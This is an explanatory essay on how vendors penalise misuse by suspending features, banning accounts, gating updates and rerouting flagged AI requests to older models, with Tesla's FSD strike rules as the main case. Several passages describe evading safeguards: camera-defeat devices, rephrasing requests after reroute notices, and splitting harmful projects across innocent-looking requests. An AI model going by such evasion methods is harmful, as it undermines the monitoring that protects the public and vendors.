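# Withholding updates and access as a tool against misuse of deployed AI

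## What a vendor can take back after release

Many products stay connected to the company that sold them. Cars download new software overnight, and most people use the leading AI models through an account on the developer's servers. This connection lets the vendor withdraw some or all of the product when a customer breaks the rules. In a 2022 release note, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, Tesla told drivers that it would suspend its driver-assistance software once inattentive driving had forced the system off five times. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when the company's monitors flagged a request to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as suspicious cyber activity, an older model, GPT-5.2, could answer instead. In 2005, Microsoft began offering only security updates to copies of Windows that had not passed a piracy check (*Windows Genuine Advantage 1.0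 Goes Live*, 2005). Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026.

Intended use is any use that a vendor permits in its terms, manual or usage policy, and misuse is any other use. Because the vendor sets these limits, misuse need not be harmful. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location, as well as repeatedly violating its usage policy. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* describes a console owner who had used a copying tool to put games he had bought onto a single memory card. Nintendo bans consoles that have loaded the tool because other people use it to run pirated games.

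A vendor can revoke access after sale or sign-up if the product depends on the vendor's servers or responds to its remote commands. A suspension removes a feature or an account for a set time or until a stated condition is met, while account termination, or a ban, is permanent. Some vendors count violations before they act, and call each counted violation a strike. A vendor can also send requests it has flagged, or those from flagged accounts, to a fallback model, which is less capable and often older. Trusted access programmes do the opposite, giving verified users capabilities withheld from everyone else. OpenAI runs one for security professionals, whose legitimate work its monitors can misclassify as an attack.

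Update gating means making a new software version available only to users who meet a condition, such as having a clean record. Much depends on whether the new version is a safety update or a feature update. A safety update (called a security update for ordinary software) fixes a fault that could harm the user or others. For example, Tesla's software release 2026.8.6.1 corrected a fault that could delay the rear camera image by up to 11 seconds, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. A feature update adds or improves abilities without fixing such a fault.

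Penalties can also go wrong in several ways. A false positive is a permitted use or innocent user that the vendor wrongly flags, such as someone who buys a second-hand game cartridge that a previous owner had cloned. Ban evasion occurs when a banned user returns to the same service under another identity, and displacement occurs when they move to a different service or to a model on their own machine.

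### Hosted models, connected devices and downloaded weights

How much of this a vendor can do depends on where the software runs.

| | Hosted model | Software on a connected device | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor can observe | Requests and answers, within its promises about data retention | Whatever logs and sensor data the device sends | Nothing directly |
| What it can withdraw | One answer, one user, one organisation or the whole model | A feature, online services, future updates | Legal permission, at most |
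| How fast | At once | When it can reach the device | No technical means |
| What the user keeps | Exported data | The device and whatever works offline | A complete working copy |
| What "older version" means | A model the vendor still chooses to run | The last release installed | Any copy that somebody has saved |

Users of a hosted model never have a copy of it. They send requests to the vendor's machines, either from a chat account or through an API (the interface that a customer's own software uses), and the vendor can inspect each request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company may temporarily revoke access to the model, and further requests return an error. If a business labels each of its end users with a unique identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the offending user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off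 the whole organisation. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, and the error can arrive partway through an answer. But hired security testers and criminal hackers use largely the same techniques, so even with complete logs, the vendor can only infer the purpose of a request from its text.

A vendor that hosts its own model can always withdraw access quickly, but withdrawing it from only the right people is harder and depends on what the vendor knows about them. An episode in June 2026 shows this, although it had nothing to do with misuse by customers. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and late on Friday 12 June the company disabled both, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bloomberg's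 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because stopping a model is much easier than sorting its users by nationality. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, according to RANE (2026).

A user who loses access to a hosted model keeps little. A person whom Anthropic has banned from a consumer account for violating its usage policy can still log in to export data or delete the account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Older versions of a hosted model are available only while the vendor keeps them running. The vendor can retire a version for everyone, and customers cannot keep it by ignoring an update. Leaving a misuser on an old hosted model is therefore a deliberate choice that requires the vendor to keep operating that model.

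Software on a connected device is a mixed case, because the owner has the product but the vendor can still reach it over a network. Tesla uses a cabin camera to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, according to its *About Self-Driving*, and it also reads vehicle logs. In April 2026 it used those logs against owners who had bought a €500 gadget that plugs into the car's internal network and unlocks Full Self-Driving in countries that have not approved it. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that owners in several countries said Tesla woke their cars remotely, detected the gadget and removed the feature. The cars still worked with basic Autopilot.

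Nintendo can permanently bar a console from its online services, according to its *Error Code* notice, and a factory reset does not lift the ban. The owner can still play offline but cannot buy from the online store or export saved games. Physical cartridges remain playable "without updates", according to Tom's Hardware. In 2025 Nintendo also reserved the right to make a tampered console "permanently unusable in whole or in part", as Fortune (2025) quotes from the user agreement. An owner can avoid these measures by keeping the device offline, but then loses everything that needs a connection.

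Tesla decides how, when and where to send each release, does not send one on request, and offers no way back to an earlier one, according to Tesla's *Software Updates*. Most downloads need Wi-Fi, though Tesla sometimes uses the cellular connection. A car that stops receiving updates keeps running the last version installed, possibly for years. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) reports that cars last about 13 years on average and that millions of older Teslas lack the hardware for full self-driving. Old software is therefore normal on the road, and a vendor that withholds updates as a penalty adds to the cars that already run it for innocent reasons.

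A vendor has the least control over a model whose weights have been downloaded. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without asking anyone. Developers present this as a benefit. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) advertises "local, private execution" and reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models since 2024, along with over 100,000 variants made by other people. Google cannot see what a privately run copy is doing, and it cannot shut that copy down. If Google publishes a better or safer version, people still have their copies of the earlier one and can pass them on.

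A company can put a downloaded model on a server and sell access to it. The company can then monitor and ban its own users, but this doesn't give the developer who released the weights any power to do the same.

### Licences that reserve a remote switch

Some developers have tried to use licences to keep some control over models they have released. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, let anyone use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The open versions, called OpenRAIL, also permit free redistribution. BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote the first such licence for a large language model, its own BLOOM. In paragraph 7, BigScience (2022) claimed the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence, and to update the model electronically. The paragraph also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". OpenRAIL-M, a licence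 for any kind of model that BigScience (2022) issued three months later, repeats the paragraph word for word.

In practice, the power in paragraph 7 to revoke access to an open model and require updates works only while the model is hosted, not after someone has downloaded it. BigCode, a successor project that released the code-writing model StarCoder, told users that the model "has no built-in mechanism for it to be restricted", but added that whoever hosts it through an API can revoke a customer's key.

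Paragraph 2 of the BigScience licence grants users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. This grant is subject to the other terms, but no clause ends it if a user breaches them. The only automatic termination concerns patent rights, and it applies to users who bring patent lawsuits. The remote-restriction and latest-version clauses in paragraph 7 may also not bind people who receive a modified model. Anyone who distributes one must include the use restrictions of paragraph 5 in the new terms, but does not have to include the paragraph 7 clauses.

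Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers its earlier Gemma models, contains the same "remotely or otherwise" phrase. It also lets Google terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete every copy. This gives Google a clearer legal claim, but the deletion depends on the user who broke the terms. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such use restrictions.

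BigScience's drafters included the latest-version duty so that users would move to a corrected release after a critical failure in a model, according to the RAIL Initiative, which maintains several of these licences. Nobody could check whether users complied, and users objected that the clause could force them to bear the cost of every update, even one of lower quality. Two later licences, OpenRAIL++-M and BigCode's, dropped it.

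After release, a licensor who learns of a violation is left with ordinary enforcement, which means writing to the user, asking the platform that hosts the files to take them down, or suing. A takedown hinders new downloads but does not affect existing copies. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell argues in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that release gives up control that no licence can fully return, and that a lawsuit can recover only what the offender has to give. He still thinks a credible legal threat can work "surprisingly well" on people whom the licensor can find and hold to account. The licence's drafters make a similar point in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, calling the restrictions a deterrent even without active enforcement but conceding that their mere presence might not be enough.

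### Removing the means, deterring and correcting

That defence of the licences relies only on deterrence. Withholding could also reduce misuse in two other ways. Each of the three has its own requirements, so a penalty that works for one may do nothing for another.

Withholding updates or access can take the tool away from the misuser. This works whatever the user's attitude, but the block must hold, and it often does not. Schneier (2005) notes in *Microsoft Permits Pirated Software to Receive Security Patches* that Microsoft's piracy check was bypassed within 24 hours. The misuse must also depend on what is withheld. A driver who abuses the current version of a driver-assistance system can keep doing so without the next update, so refusing updates does very little, whereas switching the feature off stops the abuse. The user must also lack a good substitute. Someone banned from a hosted model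 may download another whose developer cannot ban anyone. How much this weakens the ban depends on how much worse the downloadable model is for the task.

The threat of losing access can deter anyone who still has it, including people the vendor never penalises. For the threat to work, they must know the rule and the penalty beforehand, think detection reasonably likely, and stand to lose something they value. Tesla's permanent removal of Full Self-Driving, which in China extended to owners who had paid for it, should easily meet the last condition, but the loss of a free account that takes minutes to replace probably does not. Users are unaware of the rule or the penalty more often than one might expect. Nintendo put its threat to disable consoles in an agreement update that Fortune thought most users had likely not read.

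The mildest aim is to correct people who misuse a product through carelessness or ignorance. A small, prompt penalty may be enough to change what they do, but they need to know which act was at fault, be able to act differently, and have a way to regain access. Tesla's system gives a driver who looks away escalating warnings before it becomes unavailable for the rest of that drive. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. Microsoft made a particularly generous offer in 2005 to customers who had unknowingly bought counterfeit Windows. They could get a genuine copy free by filing a report and sending in proof of purchase and the fake discs, or they could file the report alone and buy Windows XP Home Edition for $99. David Lazar, Microsoft's director for genuine Windows, told eWeek for its article *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies* that the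 company was balancing the rate of conversion to genuine copies against "the public health on the Internet", which was why pirates still received security fixes.

A penalty can remove the means of misuse, deter it, or correct the user, but these aims can conflict. A permanent ban removes the means and may deter others, but it gives the banned person no reason to improve. Quietly substituting a weaker model limits what the user can do, but it neither deters nor corrects, since the user may never notice. OpenAI added a notice to its coding tool to tell users when it had rerouted their requests. The notice helps honest users who triggered the monitor by accident, but attackers can also use it to learn which requests to rephrase.

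Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take away their ability to misuse it, and can deter only the users it can identify. Correcting misuse remains more feasible than the licences' stern wording suggests. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to start with a friendly message, because the user may simply have made a mistake.

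## Suspending a feature for a time: the example of driver assistance

A vendor that suspends a feature for a time has more to decide than one that bans people outright. It must decide what counts as a strike, how many strikes to allow, how long the suspension lasts, when strikes expire, and whether they count against a person or a device. Tesla's scheme for Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a useful example because its rules are public and Tesla has changed most of them over the years. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads, but it is a Level 2 system in the standard classification of automated driving, so the driver must supervise it constantly and stays responsible for the car.

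In spring 2025 Tesla said that FSD needed a driver to intervene about once every 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving for the average North American, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Releases FSD v12.4*. At that rate, drivers who look at their phones will nearly always come to no harm, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them to stop.

### What earns a strike

As of August 2026, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's owner's manual, the car gives escalating warnings if the driver ignores a prompt to nudge the steering wheel or the cabin camera detects the driver looking away. If the driver still doesn't take the wheel, the car turns on its hazard lights and pulls over. Tesla calls it a "strikeout" when the car disables the feature for the rest of the drive, and five strikeouts now lead to a one-week suspension.

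An inattentive driver faces two penalties. The first is an immediate lockout that lasts only for that drive. The second is a strike, which stays on record when the next drive begins. Without strikes, a driver could go through the same warnings and lockout every day with no further penalty.

Early warnings carry no penalty if the driver responds to them, however many there are. Tesla also doesn't count a strike when drivers switch the system off themselves. This exemption matters for safety because drivers who feared a strike for braking or steering might hesitate when they most need to act. The high threshold also gives drivers some protection against the camera's mistakes. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices* describes an owner who held up an energy bar to test whether the camera would mistake it for a phone. The camera did, and the system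 switched off.

Tesla counts strikes against the car. The five strikes can come from "you or another driver of your vehicle", so an owner can lose FSD because of how a relative drives, while a suspended driver with a second Tesla can presumably still use FSD in that one. Counting strikes against the person would be fairer, but the car would need to identify the driver. Teslas already store some settings under driver profiles, but anyone could avoid a strike recorded there by switching profiles. Counting strikes against the car is crude but harder to evade, and it gives owners a reason to care who borrows it.

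The suspension covers FSD and Autosteer, Tesla's simpler lane-keeping feature. Adaptive cruise control and all the active safety features keep working. A suspension that also disabled automatic emergency braking would endanger everyone else on the road.

Tesla treats deliberate evasion far more severely. If a driver uses a device to trick the attention monitor, Tesla can permanently disable FSD on the car and ban future use. It similarly removed FSD in 2026 from cars with unlocking devices. The distinction is sensible because a driver who stops paying attention may improve after a warning and a week's suspension, whereas someone who has bought a device to defeat the camera has already decided to ignore the rule.

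### How Tesla changed the terms

| Version | Strikes that trigger suspension | Length of suspension | How strikes expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2022 | Three | Until Tesla resets strikes for everyone | General reset only |
| From January 2022 | Five with a cabin camera, three without | Until a general reset | General reset only |
| Software 2022.44.30 | Same | About two weeks | General reset, or after a suspension |
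| By spring 2024 | Same | One week | General reset about twice a year, or after a suspension |
| Software 2024.9.5 (May 2024) | Same | One week | One for every seven days without a strike |
| Software 2025.32 (September 2025) | Five in the current manual | One week | One after 3.5 days without a strike |

Under the earliest version of the policy, a driver who got three strikes lost FSD on city streets until Tesla chose to clear everyone's record. Not a Tesla App reported that testers had expected a reset with each new release and were frustrated when none came. Tesla raised the limit to five strikes in January 2022, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta testers' strikes for forced disengagement counts get reset*, but kept the open-ended suspension. Not a Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence* recounts that some drivers got FSD back within days and others waited more than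 six months. The length of the suspension depended on Tesla's release schedule, not on what the driver had done.

The two-week rule eventually fixed this. When Tesla first put "approximately two weeks" in its release notes, owners found that their suspensions continued anyway. Armstrong, in *Tesla Adjusts the Length of FSD Beta Suspensions With Beta*, reports that a later version also changed the message in the car, from a promise to restore the feature "with an upcoming software release" to the two-week period. InsideEVs asked its readers whether two weeks was harsh for a feature that cost up to $15,000, but noted that the old penalty had been harsher.

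Shortening the suspension did not help drivers who had fewer than five strikes. Before May 2024, those strikes stayed on record until the next general reset, which came about twice a year. A driver who got one strike a month could therefore lose FSD in the fifth month, just like a driver who got five in a week. If strikes expire, a vendor can treat these two drivers differently.

Tesla's later changes have mostly made the scheme more lenient. In 2025, the company cut the strike forgiveness window from seven days to 3.5. Teslarati's *Tesla makes big change to Full Self-Driving doghouse that drivers will like* welcomed the cut as a reward for drivers who learn from their mistakes. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) took it as a sign of growing confidence in the software.

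Tesla's manuals from the summer of 2026 keep the 2025 numbers. The Dutch edition, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, adds that drivers must watch a tutorial video and pass a short quiz before first using the feature, and must retake the quiz if they get a question wrong. This at least makes it harder for drivers to say later that they did not know they had to watch the road.

### What the expiry period does

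How long strikes take to expire largely determines which drivers the scheme suspends. Under the 2024 release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2024.9.5* reproduces, Tesla forgives one strike for each seven-day period without a new one, and every new strike restarts the timer. A driver who earns a strike every five days therefore never has one forgiven.

| Day | Strikes under the seven-day rule | Strikes under the 3.5-day rule |
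|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1, forgiven on day 8.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1, forgiven on day 13.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 1, forgiven on day 18.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 1, forgiven on day 23.5 |
| 25 | 5, suspended | 1, forgiven on day 28.5 |

Under the seven-day rule, the timer never runs out, so the strikes add up and Tesla suspends the driver on day 25. Under the 3.5-day rule, each strike expires before the driver gets the next one, so the count never passes one and the driver can keep this up for years.

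If strikes come at regular intervals shorter than the expiry period, none expires and the fifth brings a suspension. At longer intervals, the driver is never suspended. A driver can therefore get up to about one strike a week, or 52 a year, without being suspended under the seven-day rule, and about two a week, or 104 a year, under the 3.5-day rule. Each strike represents a drive on which the driver ignored a series of warnings. Five strikes in two days would bring a suspension under either rule.

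The timer also runs while the car is parked, which favours people who seldom drive. Someone who uses FSD on one trip a week and gets locked out every time will never face a suspension under the current rule. A commuter who makes ten trips a week and gets locked out on three of them, evenly spaced, will face one in under two weeks, despite misusing the system on a smaller share of trips. A vendor that wanted to penalise the rate of misuse could let strikes expire after a number of miles or trips with the feature on.

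### Whether lockouts improve attention

The most detailed evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They filmed the drivers' faces and hands and analysed the period from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. The cars had Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, which at the time judged attention only by whether the driver applied turning force to the wheel.

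Autopilot's alerts began silently, with an icon and a flashing blue light. The car then sounded one short tone, and after that two. At the last stage, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The researchers recorded 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of them ended at the first stage.

Drivers quickly learned to put their hands back on the wheel before the car made a noise, but they also took them off more often. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of alerts that went beyond the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331. Around these first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on phones, food and other distractions rose by nine points. When an alert ended,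 drivers took their hands away again about a second sooner than in the first week.

The effect on where drivers looked is less clear. Glances away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points, but glances at the display fell by eight, so the time spent watching the road probably changed little. Drivers also found ways to trigger the sensor without paying attention. They silenced 14% of alerts by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and 3% by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another body part.

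Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out is an effective deterrent to excessive misuse. The data fit that conclusion but are limited. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. There was no comparison group whose cars lacked the lockout, and all the drivers were getting used to a new car at the same time. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds, which suggests they had missed or not understood the message.

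The sensor also raises a question of fairness. In about half of the first-stage alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the alert began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Those drivers were partly to blame because they let the alerts run to the end, but they may have thought they were already doing what the first alert required. In 2024, Tesla began judging attention mainly by camera in cars that have one, when it can see the driver's eyes.

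The study did not test a suspension lasting days, but its figures suggest which drivers one would affect. The driver with 12 lockouts must have had at least five in the first week, because the other three drivers had only four between them all month. Under Tesla's 2024 rules, that driver would have lost Autopilot within that week. All the others would have stayed well below the limit, including the many drivers who spent more and more time with their hands off the wheel. A five-strike suspension can deal with a rare, persistent misuser, but shorter and more frequent lapses need earlier or stricter alerts.

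A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist supports the same conclusion. Three groups of drivers used different versions of the software. IIHS researcher Reagan said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups. He could not say for sure whether the software changes explained the differences between the groups.

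Many regular users have experienced a lockout. IIHS surveyed 600 people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Autopilot. About 40% of those with Autopilot or Super Cruise, the two systems with lockouts, said theirs had at some point switched off during a drive and would not restart, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Having a lockout is therefore not enough to prevent overconfidence, though the survey doesn't show that lockouts cause it, since the systems and their owners differ in many other ways. Many owners also misunderstand what a lockout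 is, according to earlier survey work cited by Mueller and colleagues, and a driver who mistakes it for a malfunction will learn nothing from it.

### What regulators and safety raters require

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, governs Level 2 systems in Europe and in other countries that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires manufacturers to disable the system for the rest of the drive when a driver has been insufficiently engaged for a prolonged period. Tesla's week-long suspension goes further than the regulation, which does not require a penalty that carries over to later drives.

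IIHS has asked for much the same. Its original criteria for a good rating, published before it began testing, included keeping automation "off limits for remainder of drive" once a driver had failed to respond. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that the lockout should end only when the driver switches the engine off and starts it again. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* also calls for the car to begin slowing within 35 seconds. The summary of requirements on the institute's ratings page no longer includes a lockout, but IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) still includes a test to confirm that one takes effect.

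Of the 14 systems that IIHS rated, one was acceptable overall, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Tesla's Autopilot and FSD were both poor overall and poor at monitoring the driver, but acceptable in their emergency procedures, which cover what happens when a driver stops responding. Weak monitoring makes a strike scheme less effective, because the scheme can count only the inattention that the monitor detects. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the company's December 2023 recall, as Automotive Fleet points out, so these ratings do not describe the current system.

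That recall covered more than two million cars in the United States. It followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, into crashes in which drivers using Autopilot were not paying attention. Tesla responded with a software update that made the alerts more prominent and extended suspension to drivers who repeatedly misused Autosteer. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after concluding that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. It immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes in cars that already had the update. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

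Crashes after the update do not prove that suspensions fail. Some would have happened under any scheme, and because Tesla introduced the suspension together with new alerts, crash reports alone are not enough to separate the effects of the two. But designers can learn from NHTSA's objection that a safeguard the misuser can turn off will mainly restrain people who were already careful.

### Phone use and mixed motives

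Tesla's written rules for strikes stayed the same in 2026, but its treatment of phones became confusing. In November 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text within a month or two, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*. On 4 December, when an owner asked whether the latest version allowed extended phone use, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) notes that texting while driving was illegal in 49 states. A driver who followed Musk's advice would bear the legal consequences alone.

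The August 2026 manual still tells drivers not to use handheld devices, and says that the car will remind them to pay attention if the camera detects one. In practice the car's response has varied. In late May 2026 a Teslarati writer scrolled through a phone for about 80 seconds on FSD's Standard speed setting without an alert. Tesla released another build a few days later, with more sensitive monitoring according to its release notes. When the same writer used the car's central screen in that build, a warning appeared after about 31 seconds on the faster Hurry setting, and sooner on the fastest, called Mad Max. These were one person's informal tests, and the phone test used an earlier build. Still, if a driver can use a phone for 80 seconds without a warning, the number of strikes allowed hardly matters, because the driver will not receive any.

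Musk has also undercut the rule more directly. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* that in September Musk amplified a video of a 98-year-old driver who admitted to not watching the road while using FSD. A month later Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla still sells it in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). When the chief executive says texting is fine and the manual forbids it, drivers may reasonably doubt that Tesla intends to enforce the ban.

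Tesla has commercial reasons to be lenient. Armstrong hoped that a two-week suspension would be long enough to correct drivers but short enough to avoid frustrating them and to let Tesla keep collecting driving data. Suspended customers may also cancel their subscriptions. But the direct cost of each suspension is small. Not a Tesla App reported a price of $99 a month in 2025, which makes a week of FSD worth about $23, and Tesla loses that only if it refunds the week or the customer leaves. FSD drivers in North America and China covered about 7.7 million miles a day in early 2025. If 5,000 of them were suspended and each would otherwise have driven 30 miles a day, Tesla would lose the data from about 2% of those miles.

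A stronger motive for leniency is probably to keep the product appealing. Frequent warnings and suspensions remind customers that they have bought a system they must watch, while Tesla is trying to persuade them that it will soon drive itself. Tesla also has reasons to be strict, since inattentive drivers crash, and crashes bring lawsuits and recalls. But these come later and less predictably than complaints from annoyed owners, and as long as FSD remains a Level 2 system, much of the liability falls on the driver. Such a vendor has reason to loosen the rules a little with each release. Outsiders could spot this more easily if the vendor published the number of strikes and suspensions alongside every change.

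### Signs that a scheme is too lax or too harsh

Repeated strikes without a suspension are the clearest sign that the rules are too lax. If many cars collect a strike or two every week for months, strikes expire too soon to stop the behaviour. If early warnings rise while later ones fall, as in the IIHS study, users have learned how long they can misbehave before facing consequences. The vendor can then shorten the time before the first alert, or count very frequent early alerts towards a strike. Mueller and colleagues suggest taking alert frequency into account, though they call the idea speculative.

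When penalties are too harsh, people often turn to a worse kind of misuse. TeslaMagz's *Tesla Autopilot Strike*, on a small enthusiast site, reports that some drivers were turning FSD off to use a phone or change the music without risking a strike. According to the site, Tesla thought doing these things with FSD on was safer, so it shortened the expiry period for strikes. If so, the old rule was pushing some people to text while steering manually. Stricter action against phone use in all driving might have been a better remedy, but Tesla cannot suspend someone from driving manually. Other signs of excessive harshness are strikes against drivers who were complying, and suspensions so long or unpredictable that people stop connecting them with what they did.

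Teslarati reported in 2025 that sellers on TikTok Shop and Amazon offer devices that are supposed to hide inattention from Tesla's camera. Demand for them suggests that drivers find the monitoring a nuisance, which is some evidence that it works, but inattentive drivers whose devices work are missing from the strike count. A fall in strikes is also ambiguous. Drivers may be paying more attention, or they may have learned the monitor's timing, bought a device or benefited from a less sensitive monitor. Tesla has changed both its monitor and its strike rules several times since 2022, so the number of suspensions alone would be a poor measure of how well its customers watch the road.

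## Answering flagged users with a weaker or older model

A company that hosts an AI model can send dangerous-looking requests to a fallback model, so that the user keeps the service and loses only the newest capability. Similarly, a Tesla driver who is suspended for a week loses the feature they misused but keeps the car, the cruise control and the emergency braking. Using a fallback model is milder than a ban and usually more helpful than a refusal, which leaves the user with nothing.

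When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer Fable users' questions on certain sensitive subjects. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic considered an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback also let the company release Fable sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

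Many users who are switched to a weaker or older model have done nothing wrong. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not in itself mean they have broken its rules. A downgrade becomes a penalty when the vendor applies it to all of an account's requests because of earlier ones.

### From the flag to the fallback answer

Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, first check what goes into and comes out of the main model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

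The current procedure covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the last of which Anthropic released in November 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model usually receives the same request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a switch with text that somebody else wrote.

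The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable, which they can do immediately and without approval. The classifier may flag the conversation again if the original request is still in it, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user rewrites the request or sends it to a weaker model.

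Customers who use Fable through the API get no fallback unless they set one up. According to Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 (the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards), the API blocks a flagged request and returns a category for the refusal. The customer's software can then retry the request on another model, or the customer can have Anthropic's servers do so automatically.

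Which model answers depends on the subject and on the model the user chose.

| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

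Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and now takes Fable 5's flagged biology requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Requests for attack techniques still go to Opus 4.8, even when the user started with Opus 5. A vendor should therefore choose a fallback model that lacks the particular dangerous skill, rather than simply using its second-best model. For some subjects, that may be a much older model.

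When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer requests that looked like distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model, presumably because an Opus model's reasoning is also worth copying.

### One request or the whole account

OpenAI started rerouting flagged GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, four months before Anthropic launched Fable. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's coding tool, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. The user then had to join the company's trusted access programme, which involved verifying their identity, or wait for the restriction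 to lift.

An account-level restriction affects far more requests than the ones that triggered it. Suppose a developer sends 200 requests a day and the classifier flags three. With request-level checks, the weaker model answers only those three. If the flags trigger an account-level restriction, it answers all 200, including the 197 that the classifier didn't flag.

OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases because joining Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone". A programmer whose ordinary work resembles hacking may reasonably object to proving their identity to get a coding tool back. With request-level checks, such programmers would not have to choose between proving their identity and using a worse model.

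A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking steps. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. OpenAI also still uses account-level measures. Under the procedure it introduced with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, a high volume of risky requests can lead to additional automated checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. The checks take time, but an answer that passes still comes from the model the user chose.

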